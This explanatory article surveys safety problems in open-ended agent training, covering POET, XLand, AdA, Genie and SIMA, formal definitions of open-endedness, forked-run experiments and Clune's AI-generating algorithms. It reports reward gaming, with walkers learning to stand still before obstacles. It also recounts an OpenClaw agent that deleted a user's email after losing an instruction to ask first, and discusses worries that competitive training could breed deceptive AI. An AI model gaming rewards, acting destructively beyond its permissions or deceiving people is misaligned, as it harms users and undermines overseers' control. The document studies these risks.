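# Safety problems peculiar to open-ended agent training

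## How open-ended agent training works

Open-ended agent training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program keeps making new tasks or worlds for agents to learn from, with no final task that ends the process. Most AI systems have learned from problems that people picked, such as a board game, a collection of photographs to label, or a set of coding exercises. In open-ended training, people instead write the program that makes the problems during the run. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, give the usual reason for trying this. Nobody knows which series of problems leads from present systems to general intelligence, and natural evolution, the only process that has produced human-level intelligence, generated problems such as tall trees along with solutions such as giraffes. Safety concerns arise because, when nobody has chosen the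 tasks, it is harder to know in advance what an agent will be able to do after learning from them, or what it will be trying to do.

The agents mostly learn by reinforcement learning, a formal version of trial and error. An agent, usually a neural network, observes its surroundings and picks an action. The environment, which might be a video game or a simulated obstacle course, changes in response, and a rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward. The agent's way of choosing actions based on its observations is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (one complete attempt at the task). The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward rule and the choice of environments.

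Methods differ in how they supply those environments. The least open-ended methods use a single fixed task, such as the game of Go. Others vary a single task at random, changing the layout, the starting position or the opponents from episode to episode while the goal stays the same. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) observe in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that agents trained this way can handle unfamiliar maps and opponents but may still fail completely when the goal changes. More open-ended methods use a curriculum that adapts to the agent, in which a program tracks the agent's scores and picks tasks slightly beyond its current ability. The most open-ended methods use an environment generator (the part of the system that makes new worlds or tasks) that never stops, so that each new level can develop from earlier ones. A level is one product of the generator,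 such as a single maze layout. The boundaries between these methods are blurry, and several well-known systems are less open-ended than their titles suggest.

### One turn of the POET loop

POET, which Wang and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, trains agents on two-dimensional obstacle courses. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers with a motor at each hip and knee. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for motor effort, and loses 100 for falling. A handful of parameters set the height of a course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

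The program keeps a list of pairs, each with a course and a neural network that controls the walker on it. The list starts with a single pair, which combines flat ground with a random network.

POET starts each iteration by picking a course whose walker already scores 200 or more. It copies the course's parameters and changes some of them at random, for instance making the gaps slightly wider or narrower. It repeats this until it has 512 candidate courses.

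POET then tests each candidate course by running a walker on it, using a network inherited from the parent course. It discards the course if the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and favours the most novel of the rest. Wang and colleagues deliberately set the lower limit well below 230, the score that counts as success. This lets POET also admit courses that no current walker can finish, provided they look learnable. An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a new maze only if an existing maze-solver could already get through it, so difficulty could rise only by drift.

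At regular intervals, POET tests the networks from all the other courses on each course in the list. If one of them scores higher than the course's current network, a copy of it replaces that network. Between these tests, every network keeps training on its own course. The optimizer, evolution strategies, creates 512 slightly altered copies of a network, scores them all, and moves the network's weights towards the better ones. In the main experiments, the list held 20 courses, and POET removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

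Transfers between courses mattered a great deal. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to move without fully standing up, which works well enough when nothing is in the way. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps and kept stumbling. After several hundred more iterations, that copy had learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching walker and eventually scored 349, compared with the crouching walker's 309. When Wang and colleagues trained the original crouching walker for 3,000 iterations without transfers, its gait did not substantially change. Across three full runs, the newcomer replaced the existing walker in about half of the roughly 19,000 contests per run. With transfers disabled, POET solved no courses in the hardest of its three difficulty classes.

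Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could match POET's results. They took courses that POET had invented and solved, and ran the same optimizer from scratch five times on each. On three of these courses the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers moved up to the first serious obstacle and stood still, which avoided the penalty for falling. In a second comparison, the optimizer trained on gradually harder courses leading to each target, with as much computation as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest class of targets but fell well short for the other two. The comparison favours POET somewhat, since all the test courses were ones it had already solved, and Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Still, the results are decent evidence that some skills are easier to reach through a search that does not aim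 at them.

POET's experiments were more limited than the word "endlessly" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Every terrain parameter had a maximum, so the difficulty could eventually stop increasing, and the walker's body never changed. POET invented new courses, but the reward rule was the same on all of them, and people had chosen it. Wang and colleagues called the invention of new reward rules a natural next step. *Enhanced POET* (2020) introduces a successor algorithm and lists the balance between creativity and optimization among the difficulties the original left open. Jeff Clune, one of POET's two senior authors, later proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn their own architectures and learning rules as well as their training environments.

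### Stepping stones and archives

POET's practice of keeping many half-finished solutions comes from an older branch of evolutionary computing. An ordinary optimizer keeps whatever scores best and drops the rest. This fails when the route to a good solution runs through intermediate results that score poorly and don't resemble it. Researchers in this field call these results stepping stones. Novelty search, an early attempt to solve this problem, ignored the score entirely. It kept an archive of past behaviours and selected new candidates only for being different from those in the archive.

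Quality-diversity search brings the score back, but only within niches. It divides possible behaviours into many niches, stores the best example found so far in each, and regularly tests the offspring of one niche in the others. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the Innovation Engine, which evolves pictures. Each niche is a category of image, and an image classifier scores the pictures. Every new picture competes in all the categories, and the ancestors of a winner in one category were often champions in apparently unrelated ones. POET applies the same idea with obstacle courses as the niches, and keeps adding niches during the run.

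This makes it hard for overseers of such a search to judge which items in the archive are promising. An item may be valuable because of a descendant that does not exist yet, and its current score is a poor guide to that future value.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand, which Stooke and colleagues describe, took adaptive task generation from a two-legged walker in two dimensions to three-dimensional worlds with up to three players, and it shows how many tasks such a system can generate. People supplied the parts: a set of terrain tiles, objects in four shapes and three colours, two gadgets, and about 200 basic statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal combines these statements with "and" and "or". For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow one while seeing an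 opponent. The player gets a reward of 1 for every time step at which its goal is met.

With three alternatives per goal and three statements in each, Stooke and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10^37 different two-player games, not counting variations in terrain. A nine-by-nine grid alone has more than 10^16 possible terrain layouts. Their agent trained on 700,000 games, fewer than one in 10^31 of those available. People wrote the grammar for the games, and a program used it to generate them.

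The system also chose which games to use. For each proposed task, it ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acted at random. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored high, the agent reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The thresholds for these three rules also changed during training. DeepMind trained a population of agents side by side, each with its own thresholds, and from time to time replaced a worse agent's settings with a slightly altered copy of a clearly better agent's. So the training process, rather than the designers, set both the tasks and the standard for what was "too hard". After five generations, the agent scored some reward on every test task that humans could solve, and it did well at versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never practised.

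*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), introduced the successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent). The team added rules about what happens when objects meet (a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube) and sometimes hid those rules, so the agent had to experiment. The team says this extended world has more than 10^40 possible tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks outside the training set, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as fast as human players did.

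AdA is a borderline case. The team drew its largest pool, 25 billion tasks, before training started, and the curriculum only chose among them. One selection method kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the agent's return (its total reward) and the best return possible. Strictly speaking, this is an adaptive curriculum over a fixed set of tasks, although the paper's title includes "open-ended". The distinction hardly matters to someone reviewing the tasks, since nobody can read 25 billion of them. It matters more for what the tasks can contain. Everything in XLand, from either period, is built from parts that people wrote, and no run can produce a task about anything else.

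### Worlds from learned models

That limit has since loosened. Newer systems replace the grammar of tiles and objects with a world model, a neural network that has learned to simulate an environment. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2, which makes a playable 3D world from a single image, as a source of unlimited training environments for future agents. Its successor, Genie 3, announced in August 2025, starts from a written description and generates the world at 24 frames per second in response to the player's actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). A user can change the weather or add a character mid-session by typing. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also placed an existing agent, SIMA, in these worlds and gave it goals to pursue. Genie 3 had no information about those goals and only simulated the results of SIMA's actions.

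A few months later, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) trained an agent built on a Gemini model. The agent sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It first learns from recordings of human play and can then keep learning without them. Gemini proposes a task and estimates the reward for the agent's attempt. The attempt is added to a bank of experience, which is used to train the next version of the agent. Google DeepMind ran this cycle in commercial games and in worlds generated by Genie.

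The change in the reward is probably as important as the change in environments. In XLand the program could check exactly whether a goal was met, because people had defined every term in it. In the SIMA 2 cycle another model estimates the reward, so the agent also learns from that model's errors. Training on fixed tasks carries the same risk if it uses a learned judge, but people can at least check the judge against the list of tasks.

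None of this amounts to an endless curriculum yet. Google DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that need many reasoning steps, has a short memory, and is imprecise with fine control. Genie 3 can keep a world going for only a few minutes. The next version, Genie 4, adds sound and more realistic physics. It was announced on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and opened to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The few-minute limit remains, and objects can still drift or change during a session. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists, as a future application, worlds in which agents like SIMA learn new skills. It also describes an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a multi-step plan and passes each step to Genie as a caption while the simulation runs.

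In a separate line of work, language-model agents rewrite their own code instead of training in simulated worlds, and an archive of earlier versions provides the stepping stones. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a prominent example.

### Three worries about safety

The first worry is that open-ended training gives agents abilities and goals that nobody specified. Training on a fixed task can do something similar. For example, the walkers' designers wanted them to cross the gap, but the penalty for falling taught them to stop in front of it. It is unclear whether an endless supply of tasks that nobody chose makes this problem worse or creates a different kind of problem.

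The second problem is evaluation. A safety test covers the situations its writers thought of, and an agent whose tasks keep changing may be facing different ones by the time the test is ready. Stooke and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they measured skill. Their training measure scored agents against the best play known so far, so it changed with every generation, and they needed a separate, frozen test set to report results. Developers who train on fixed tasks also have to update their tests, but they know which tasks the agent has practised.

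The third worry is that safeguards may hinder the search they are supposed to make safe. If valuable results depend on stepping stones that look useless or odd, a rule that removes suspicious intermediate results could also prevent the valuable ones. POET without transfers gives some idea of how sensitive such a search can be, although transfer was switched off as an experimental control, not as a safety measure. A developer with a fixed target can measure how much a restriction lowers the score, but in a search without a target, the restriction might prevent a discovery nobody expected, and no score would record the loss.

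## Open-endedness defined, and whether unpredictability follows from it

Much of the safety worry about open-ended training rests on the claim that nobody can predict a process that keeps producing new things, so nobody can know in advance whether those things will do harm. Whether the claim holds depends on what "open-ended" means. The safety debate has largely borrowed its definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024), a position paper by eight researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper defines open-endedness by what an observer can predict about the system, regardless of its internal mechanism.

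### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be almost anything, such as obstacle courses, trained agents or scientific papers. An observer, who may be a person or a program, examines the artifacts in order and builds a statistical model that predicts later ones. A loss function, chosen without any knowledge of the system, measures how bad each prediction is. Let ℓ(t, T) be the loss when an observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts artifact T. Let E be the average over chance, which one could estimate by watching many identical copies of the system.

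The system is *novel* if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at time t, then for any artifact produced after t, a later one will be harder for the observer to predict.

The system is *learnable* if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here artifact T stays fixed while the history grows, and an observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts T better.

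Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for a given observer if and only if the observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Their example is a machine that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them but find nothing new. A human engineering student would find them novel and could learn from them. The loss function represents what the observer finds interesting. For example, a student reading a laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font and try to predict the methods.

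The two conditions don't determine whether the *next* artifact becomes harder to predict as the process goes on. Both hold for each of three expected losses, where t is the index of the last artifact seen and T is the index of the one predicted. If the expected loss is T − t, the loss on the next artifact is always 1. If it is T − t/2, predictions of the next artifact get steadily worse. If it is 1 − t/T, the loss never exceeds 1 and predictions of the next artifact approach perfection. All three systems count as open-ended, but an overseer would have a very different job with each.

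### Noise, obstacle courses and living things

A television showing random static fails the test because it lacks novelty. A viewer can learn the statistics of the static, but once the viewer stops learning, every future frame is equally hard to predict. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that switches now and then to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. It may keep surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

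A generator that makes only one kind of obstacle course can count as open-ended for a while. In POET, each course is a small change to an earlier one, so past courses help predict the next. Later courses are also harder to predict from the early flat ones. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can solve every terrain that its capped parameters allow. They handle such cases by calling a system open-ended up to a time horizon, which they put at about one month of training for DeepMind's AdA agent.

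Whether a system meets the definition does not depend on whether its tasks are fixed or generated. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which trained for a single game with unchanging rules. It kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who improved by studying them. Conversely, a program could generate random mazes forever and never produce anything novel in the required sense. Language models trained on a fixed collection of text also fail to meet the definition, because an observer able to model that collection eventually has nothing left to learn.

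The definition most needs to cover biological evolution, and it probably does. Someone who knew only single-celled life would have done badly at predicting giraffes, and knowing about early mammals would have helped. The strict wording is still awkward, since it requires *every* extension of the record to improve the prediction of *every* later organism, and another million years of bacteria might add nothing useful about giraffes. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse. No rewording solves the further problem that the definition averages over copies of the system, while life on Earth has run only once.

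Researchers who study evolution have usually defined open-endedness by what it requires. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they reproduce; their evolution must create new ways of meeting that criterion; they must decide for themselves how to interact with the world; and their encoding must not limit how complex they can become. An engineer can check a design against these conditions before running it. POET does not meet the last one, because its terrain is capped and its walker's body never changes. A definition based on an observer cannot be checked this early, but it also applies to systems that do not evolve. Olivier Sigaud and colleagues also used an observer in 2023, and required only that, at any point in the process, something new to that observer is still to come. Hughes and colleagues object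 that this definition counts television static as open-ended.

### From novelty to unforeseeable harm

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adopt the definition and argue from it that open-ended AI is intrinsically unpredictable. Their reasoning has these steps:

1. An open-ended system is novel, so for an observer at any time t there is always some later artifact with a higher expected loss.
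2. A lower loss means that the observer's model gave the artifact a higher probability. This is true of common losses such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability.
3. So there are always later artifacts to which the observer gives a lower expected probability.
4. Some of those artifacts may be dangerous. A system that makes scientific discoveries might find one that enables a biological weapon.
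5. No fixed objective makes up for the lost predictability. In ordinary reinforcement learning one can at least expect behaviour that earns a high reward, whereas an open-ended search often rewards behaviour for being different.
6. So people at time t have a limited ability to anticipate harmful outcomes.

The move from expected loss to expected probability is a mistake as it stands. Lower loss means higher probability for a single artifact, but not necessarily on average. An observer who always gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of about 0.69. If a second observer gives the outcome 0.99 in 60% of cases and 0.01 in the other 40%, the average loss is much higher, about 1.85, but the average probability is also higher, at 0.598. A system could therefore become more novel while the average probability rose.

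The claim is easy to correct by using the *geometric* mean of the probabilities. A higher average log loss does imply a lower geometric mean, which in this example falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. The corrected claim may even support Sheth and colleagues' argument better, because the second observer is usually right but sometimes catastrophically wrong, and that is a worrying way for a safety forecast to fail.

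The inference from unpredictable artifacts to unpredictable harm is weaker. Sheth and colleagues define risk separately from predictability, as the harm h(A) that an observer expects from an artifact A given what the observer knows. If h is zero for everything a system can produce, the risk is zero however surprising the products are. The layout of POET's thousandth obstacle course was unpredictable, but the course was always going to consist of stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground inside a simulator. Harm can also be predictable, as when a system keeps producing the same dangerous thing.

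Coarse properties are often easier to predict than details. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War. Tiny changes to a program can reverse the result of a battle, yet a linear model given only a numerical summary of a program's source code could explain about 46% of the variation in how well programs did in general against human-written opponents. Its predictions are far from reliable, but making them doesn't require running any battles.

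To close the gap, the argument needs the further premise that the features which keep surprising the observer are the ones that matter for harm. The definition allows this, since the observer may choose a loss function that scores predictions of harm. But a system can be open-ended in its walking styles without being open-ended in its dangers, so anyone making the argument would have to show that the premise holds for each system. It looks false for POET and XLand, whose worlds contain only parts that people supplied. It is much more plausible for an agent that can write and run arbitrary code with internet access, because no list of parts limits what it might do.

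Novelty is also defined for an observer who has stopped learning, but real overseers can keep learning. The condition therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that an assessment made at time t and never revised will become a worse and worse guide to some of what comes later. Sheth and colleagues also draw this conclusion, and treat a safety certificate as something that can expire. If an overseer keeps watching, learnability guarantees that their predictions of any given artifact will improve as it approaches. How good the predictions are when it arrives depends on the system, as the three loss formulas above show.

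The remark about fixed objectives does not follow from the definition, since AlphaGo pursued one fixed objective and still qualifies as open-ended. A fixed reward also does not make behaviour easy to foresee. The walkers that learned to stop in front of obstacles were rewarded for moving forward. Knowing the reward or the list of tasks does narrow the possibilities, so ordinary training is more predictable, but only in degree. It would differ in kind only if the dangers of open-ended training kept becoming stranger without limit, and the agent-training systems that Hughes and colleagues examined all level off.

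Sheth and colleagues cite a real incident in support. An agent built on OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act on a user's accounts, began deleting a user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed the record of the session and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The user could not stop the agent remotely. The failure was serious and would have been hard to foresee in detail, but the agent was pursuing an ordinary task and had only lost a constraint. The incident is evidence about long-running agents, whether or not their training was open-ended. Sheth and colleagues present it as a precursor and say that many of the risks exist in weaker form in only partly adaptive systems.

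### What learnability offers an overseer

Hughes and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same definition. If a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. Losing human understanding is then a failure of open-endedness as well as a danger. They conclude that builders have a practical reason to make such a system explain itself, and they call solving these safety problems a minimum specification for a system worth building. They suggest automated tools for interpreting agents, and systems designed to teach the people observing them.

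This gives developers a good reason to care about explanation, but nothing in the definition forces them to provide it. If observers can no longer understand a system, it stops counting as open-ended but keeps running. A company might also be content with products that work but that nobody understands.

The choice of human observer also matters. Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, stops being learnable at some point for an average Go player, who cannot work out how to use its unusual style, while experts continue to learn from it. They also imagine a reader working through ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, early articles fade and later ones stop making sense. An overseer of a fast search could reach that state quickly. In practice, a developer may have a language model judge which artifacts are interesting. The search then favors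 artifacts that are learnable for the model, but not necessarily for people.

An observer can study a system closely and still miss a great deal about it. Researchers found strategies that beat strong AlphaZero-style Go programs and that amateurs could learn to play. Expert players had studied such programs for years without finding the weakness. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that a system can be novel and learnable without covering the whole problem. Being able to predict an open-ended system also doesn't mean being able to control it. They list steering such a system towards an objective, while keeping it open-ended, among the unsolved problems.

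### Replaying the tape of life

The definitions do not settle the empirical question of whether running the same open-ended process again would produce roughly the same things. This matters for safety because if it would, a developer with no theory of what a search will find could still run a copy in isolation to find out.

Biologists have argued about this since 1989, when the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it play again. He doubted that anything like humans would appear a second time. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould conflated the question of whether identical starting conditions would lead to different outcomes with the question of whether a small change at the start would. Microbiologists have since done the experiment many times on a small scale, although Gould thought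 nobody could do it.

In the best-known case, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone in 1988. They have lived in the same low-sugar broth ever since, and his laboratory freezes a sample of each every 500 generations. After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve were fitter, grew faster and had larger cells. Mutations had often occurred in the same genes across populations, though rarely at the same position within the gene. Half of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates. Populations that did about equally well in the broth differed considerably when researchers fed them something else.

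The broth contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot consume when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to live on it, after about 31,000 generations, and its numbers then rose several-fold. To find out why, Blount and his co-workers used frozen samples to restart the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change, of no obvious importance when it happened, had made the new ability possible.

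A population's history does not always determine how it later evolves. In another experiment that Blount and colleagues describe, researchers took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and moved its descendants to a broth with a different sugar, maltose. The clones initially differed greatly in how well they grew there, but most of the difference was gone a thousand generations later. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies and found that overall fitness is usually the most repeatable outcome, visible traits less so, and exact genetic changes least. Two lineages are less likely to end up alike the longer they have been apart and the more their past environments differed. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, likewise argues that some predictability can emerge at higher levels although individual mutations are unpredictable.

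The mixed result offers only limited reassurance about AI. Replays predict fitness best, and the analogue of fitness in AI is score in the training environment. A safety assessor wants to know about rare new abilities and behaviour in other environments, and the bacteria diverged on both. Lenski's experiment is also closer to ordinary training than to open-ended training, because the environment stayed the same for decades, yet citrate use still came as a surprise. Fixed tasks therefore do not remove the problem, though an environment generator adds another source of divergence, because an early accident can change which tasks exist later.

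Digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, make such experiments easier. *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021) describes three influences that researchers try to separate: adaptation, chance and history (what a population inherits from its past). For *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami evolved clones of digital populations in one environment and then moved them to another. The clones adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness, more so when the two environments were similar than when they were very different. POET makes each new course a slight variation on an earlier one, so this result suggests that history would have a strong influence there, though nobody has measured it.

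### Forking a run

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests that small early differences in an open-ended search might make its products impossible to predict, but also that the search might keep returning to higher-level regularities. The paper proposes an experiment that could help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, save it, and continue it as several independent copies with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices). They would then measure how far the copies diverge.

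No one appears to have published a forked run of POET, XLand or any comparable system for training agents by late 2026. The closest work is in artificial life. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) uses Flow-Lenia, a simulation in which patterns of matter move and hold together somewhat like living cells. The researchers saved exact states and forked each into runs with fresh randomness. States whose parts were moving in more varied ways led to futures that differed more, so a measurement taken at the fork gave some indication of how unpredictable the future would be. Such a measurement would be very useful in a training run, but nothing in Flow-Lenia learns a task, and it is unknown whether a similar signal exists for agents.

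Several recent studies compare whole runs driven by language models. In *Digital Red Queen*, each round evolves a new program to beat all the previous winners, and Kumar and colleagues found that separate runs grew more alike in behaviour as the rounds went by. This looks like one of the regularities that Ecoffet and colleagues hoped for, but part of it may come from the set-up. The objective changes less each round, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because each new winner joins a longer list of opponents. The search may therefore be converging because it is becoming less open-ended.

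*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote a program 300 times per chain, with 30 independent chains for each of four prompts. One prompt led to an average of 269 different programs with 140 underlying structures, while another led to an average of 1.7 structures. Chains with the same prompt were so consistent that one could predict the amount of variety from the prompt alone, though not which programs would appear.

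*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) also found stable totals but varying results on individual tasks, in a search over a fixed set of 120 tasks. Eight runs began with the same samples and seed. Under the stricter scoring, each solved between 58 and 64 tasks, but the outcome of 23 tasks varied between runs. If one of those 23 had been a dangerous capability, the stable total would have been falsely reassuring. The runs differed because the commercial language model in the loop does not always give the same answer to the same request. *Habitats* (2026), a system that evolves its agents' reward functions, has the same problem. Its developers report that they can fix their own random seeds but not Gemini's, so they cannot guarantee an exact repeat of a run.

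Forking a modern system is therefore harder than copying a file. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that copies restored from a snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 test states, which looked like proof that the method worked. But they departed from the original run in many of those states, because the snapshot had not recorded the original's position in its stream of random numbers. When the experimenters restored that position too, the differences disappeared. A forked-run study needs at least one copy that is shown to continue as the original did, because otherwise researchers cannot distinguish the effects of chance from those of copying errors.

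It would also need more than one fork, because a single fork shows only how much chance matters after that moment. The citrate replays started from 16 different moments and so showed when the outcome became likely. A developer who found a dangerous ability in a finished agent could likewise use saved checkpoints to learn whether the ability was bound to appear or depended on an early accident. The main difficulty is the time this would take. Blount and his co-workers could replay their bacteria's evolution thousands of times, but a single run on the scale of AdA takes about a month to reach the point where novelty begins to level off.

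## AI-generating algorithms as a route to general AI, and their risks

An unpredictable search is a minor concern when it only produces walkers in a simulator. The stakes would be far higher if it produced an AI as capable as a person, as some researchers hope. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) sets out a plan for achieving this. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is a program that starts from simple ingredients and learns how to produce general AI, by which Clune loosely means AI at least as smart as humans. Clune urged researchers to put much more effort into this approach, but also said it was more dangerous than the usual way of building AI and explained why.

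### What an AI-GA would learn

Clune describes most researchers as being on a "manual path". They look for the parts that intelligence might need, such as attention mechanisms, kinds of memory and methods of exploration, and assume that someone will eventually put them together. Clune lists more than fifty candidate parts and says the list is far from complete. The parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and the more ambitious attempts to combine them had used only about six to thirteen. He compares the final assembly to the Apollo programme, and doubts that researchers would take it on in a culture built on small teams and frequent papers.

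An AI-GA would learn the parts instead, and Clune divides the work into three "pillars". One is the neural network's architecture, meaning how many components it has and how they connect. A search program proposes architectures, trains each one, and keeps those that learn best. Another is the learning algorithm. Some methods search for starting weights that let a standard algorithm quickly learn any of a range of tasks. Others train a network with internal memory to learn new tasks through changes in its activity, while its weights stay fixed.

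The remaining pillar is the training environment, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied. The program has to invent the tasks, present them in a useful order, and write the reward function that defines success in each one. In POET, his group's first step, and in XLand, people still wrote the reward rule or the vocabulary for goals. A complete AI-GA would take over both the reward and the choice of tasks, the two means by which designers normally convey their intentions to an agent.

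The generator needs its own standard for judging environments, and Clune says he does not know what it should be. His most promising candidate is that agents from earlier environments should learn the new one faster than they would from scratch, and that it should be neither too easy nor too hard for them to make progress. This is a sensible test of whether an environment teaches something, but it does not measure what the agents end up pursuing.

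### Why it might be faster

Clune's main argument is historical. Researchers in computer vision spent years designing feature detectors by hand, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. By 2019, automatic search had also produced some of the best architectures for classifying images. Clune expected learning and search to replace hand design in the rest of machine learning too. He also thought that AI-GAs would make good use of growing computing power and need fewer hand-made parts, and that small teams could start on them straight away.

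His other argument is that the approach has already worked once, since Darwinian evolution produced the human mind from simple replicators. This shows that it is possible, but evolution had a whole planet to work with. Clune's plan depends on finding out what made evolution effective and reproducing it with many orders of magnitude less computation. He admits that nobody knows all the ingredients. The history of computer vision is also inconclusive, because people still chose the task and supplied the labelled pictures. Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely than not to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain, and he expected the manual path to give better results in the near and middle term.

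### An AI-GA that stops

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) need not be open-ended. Clune's example is a program that aims to produce an AI capable of passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse convincingly as a human. Once it produced such an AI, the program would halt because it would have nothing left to optimize. Conversely, a program that kept inventing new kinds of music forever would be open-ended but would not produce general AI.

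Clune expects a successful AI-GA to be open-ended, because he thinks optimizing directly for a distant goal works poorly. Someone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would have no basis for choosing among them, since every bacterium scores zero. Pursuing a goal directly can also mislead, as rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have produced the microwave oven, whose crucial technology came from radar. He thinks direct optimization works well for modest goals that the learner is already close to reaching.

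The distinction matters for safety because most of Clune's concerns would apply even if the process ended. If an AI-GA stopped once its agent passed the Turing test, developers could test the final agent, but they would still not have chosen its tasks, rewards, or architecture. The risks come mainly from automating the design of the learner and its world. Open-endedness adds the problem that testing never finishes.

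### A sudden jump

Clune's largest concern specific to AI-GAs is that, by definition, they are meant to start a runaway process. Researchers might run one for years with few results, then add a missing ingredient and get a general AI from an amount of computation that had previously produced nothing of interest. The first person to succeed might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely soon and expected much progress first, but he did not rule out a large jump at a time when nobody thought an AI-GA was near.

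So far, POET and AdA have improved for a while and then leveled off. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes language models that search for better ways to train other models. Of the three models whose scaling it discusses, only Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving clearly as the search grew, while Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to saturate early. Newer models may do better. At AI companies, the visible effect of AI assistance has been faster progress, without a sudden leap. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most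 useful.

None of this refutes Clune, because on his hypothesis the period before the jump would look uneventful. That makes the claim hard to test, and a developer who took it seriously would have to contain even unimpressive runs.

Clune also contrasted AI-GAs with ordinary training, writing that no amount of computation would make a program that learns to recognize images, play Go or generate text suddenly sentient. Nobody can yet check the claim about sentience, but as a guide to where general ability would come from, it now looks wrong, since the most general AI systems today are models that began by learning to predict text. These models also surprise their developers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that anyone clearly anticipated several of the safety failures that leading models have shown in the past two years. Ordinary training and AI-GAs therefore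 differ in how unpredictable they are, not in whether they are unpredictable. A developer who enlarges a fixed design can test smaller versions first, whereas an AI-GA may change the design during the run.

### Do competitive worlds breed vices?

Clune also worries that an AI-GA's products are less likely to share human values, because its designers have less control. Someone might copy the ruthless competition of natural evolution, hoping to get results faster. This could produce an AI with what he calls "human vices", including violence, hatred, jealousy and deception, because those traits helped its ancestors survive. A researcher could also do this by accident, without noticing what the incentives encouraged. If competition were the faster method, or people believed it was, some would use it despite the risk.

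Clune's claim applies only if an AI-GA contains rivals, and it need not contain any. The walkers in POET, for example, never meet. Researchers have tested the competitive case for decades by letting simple agents evolve or learn in worlds where they compete.

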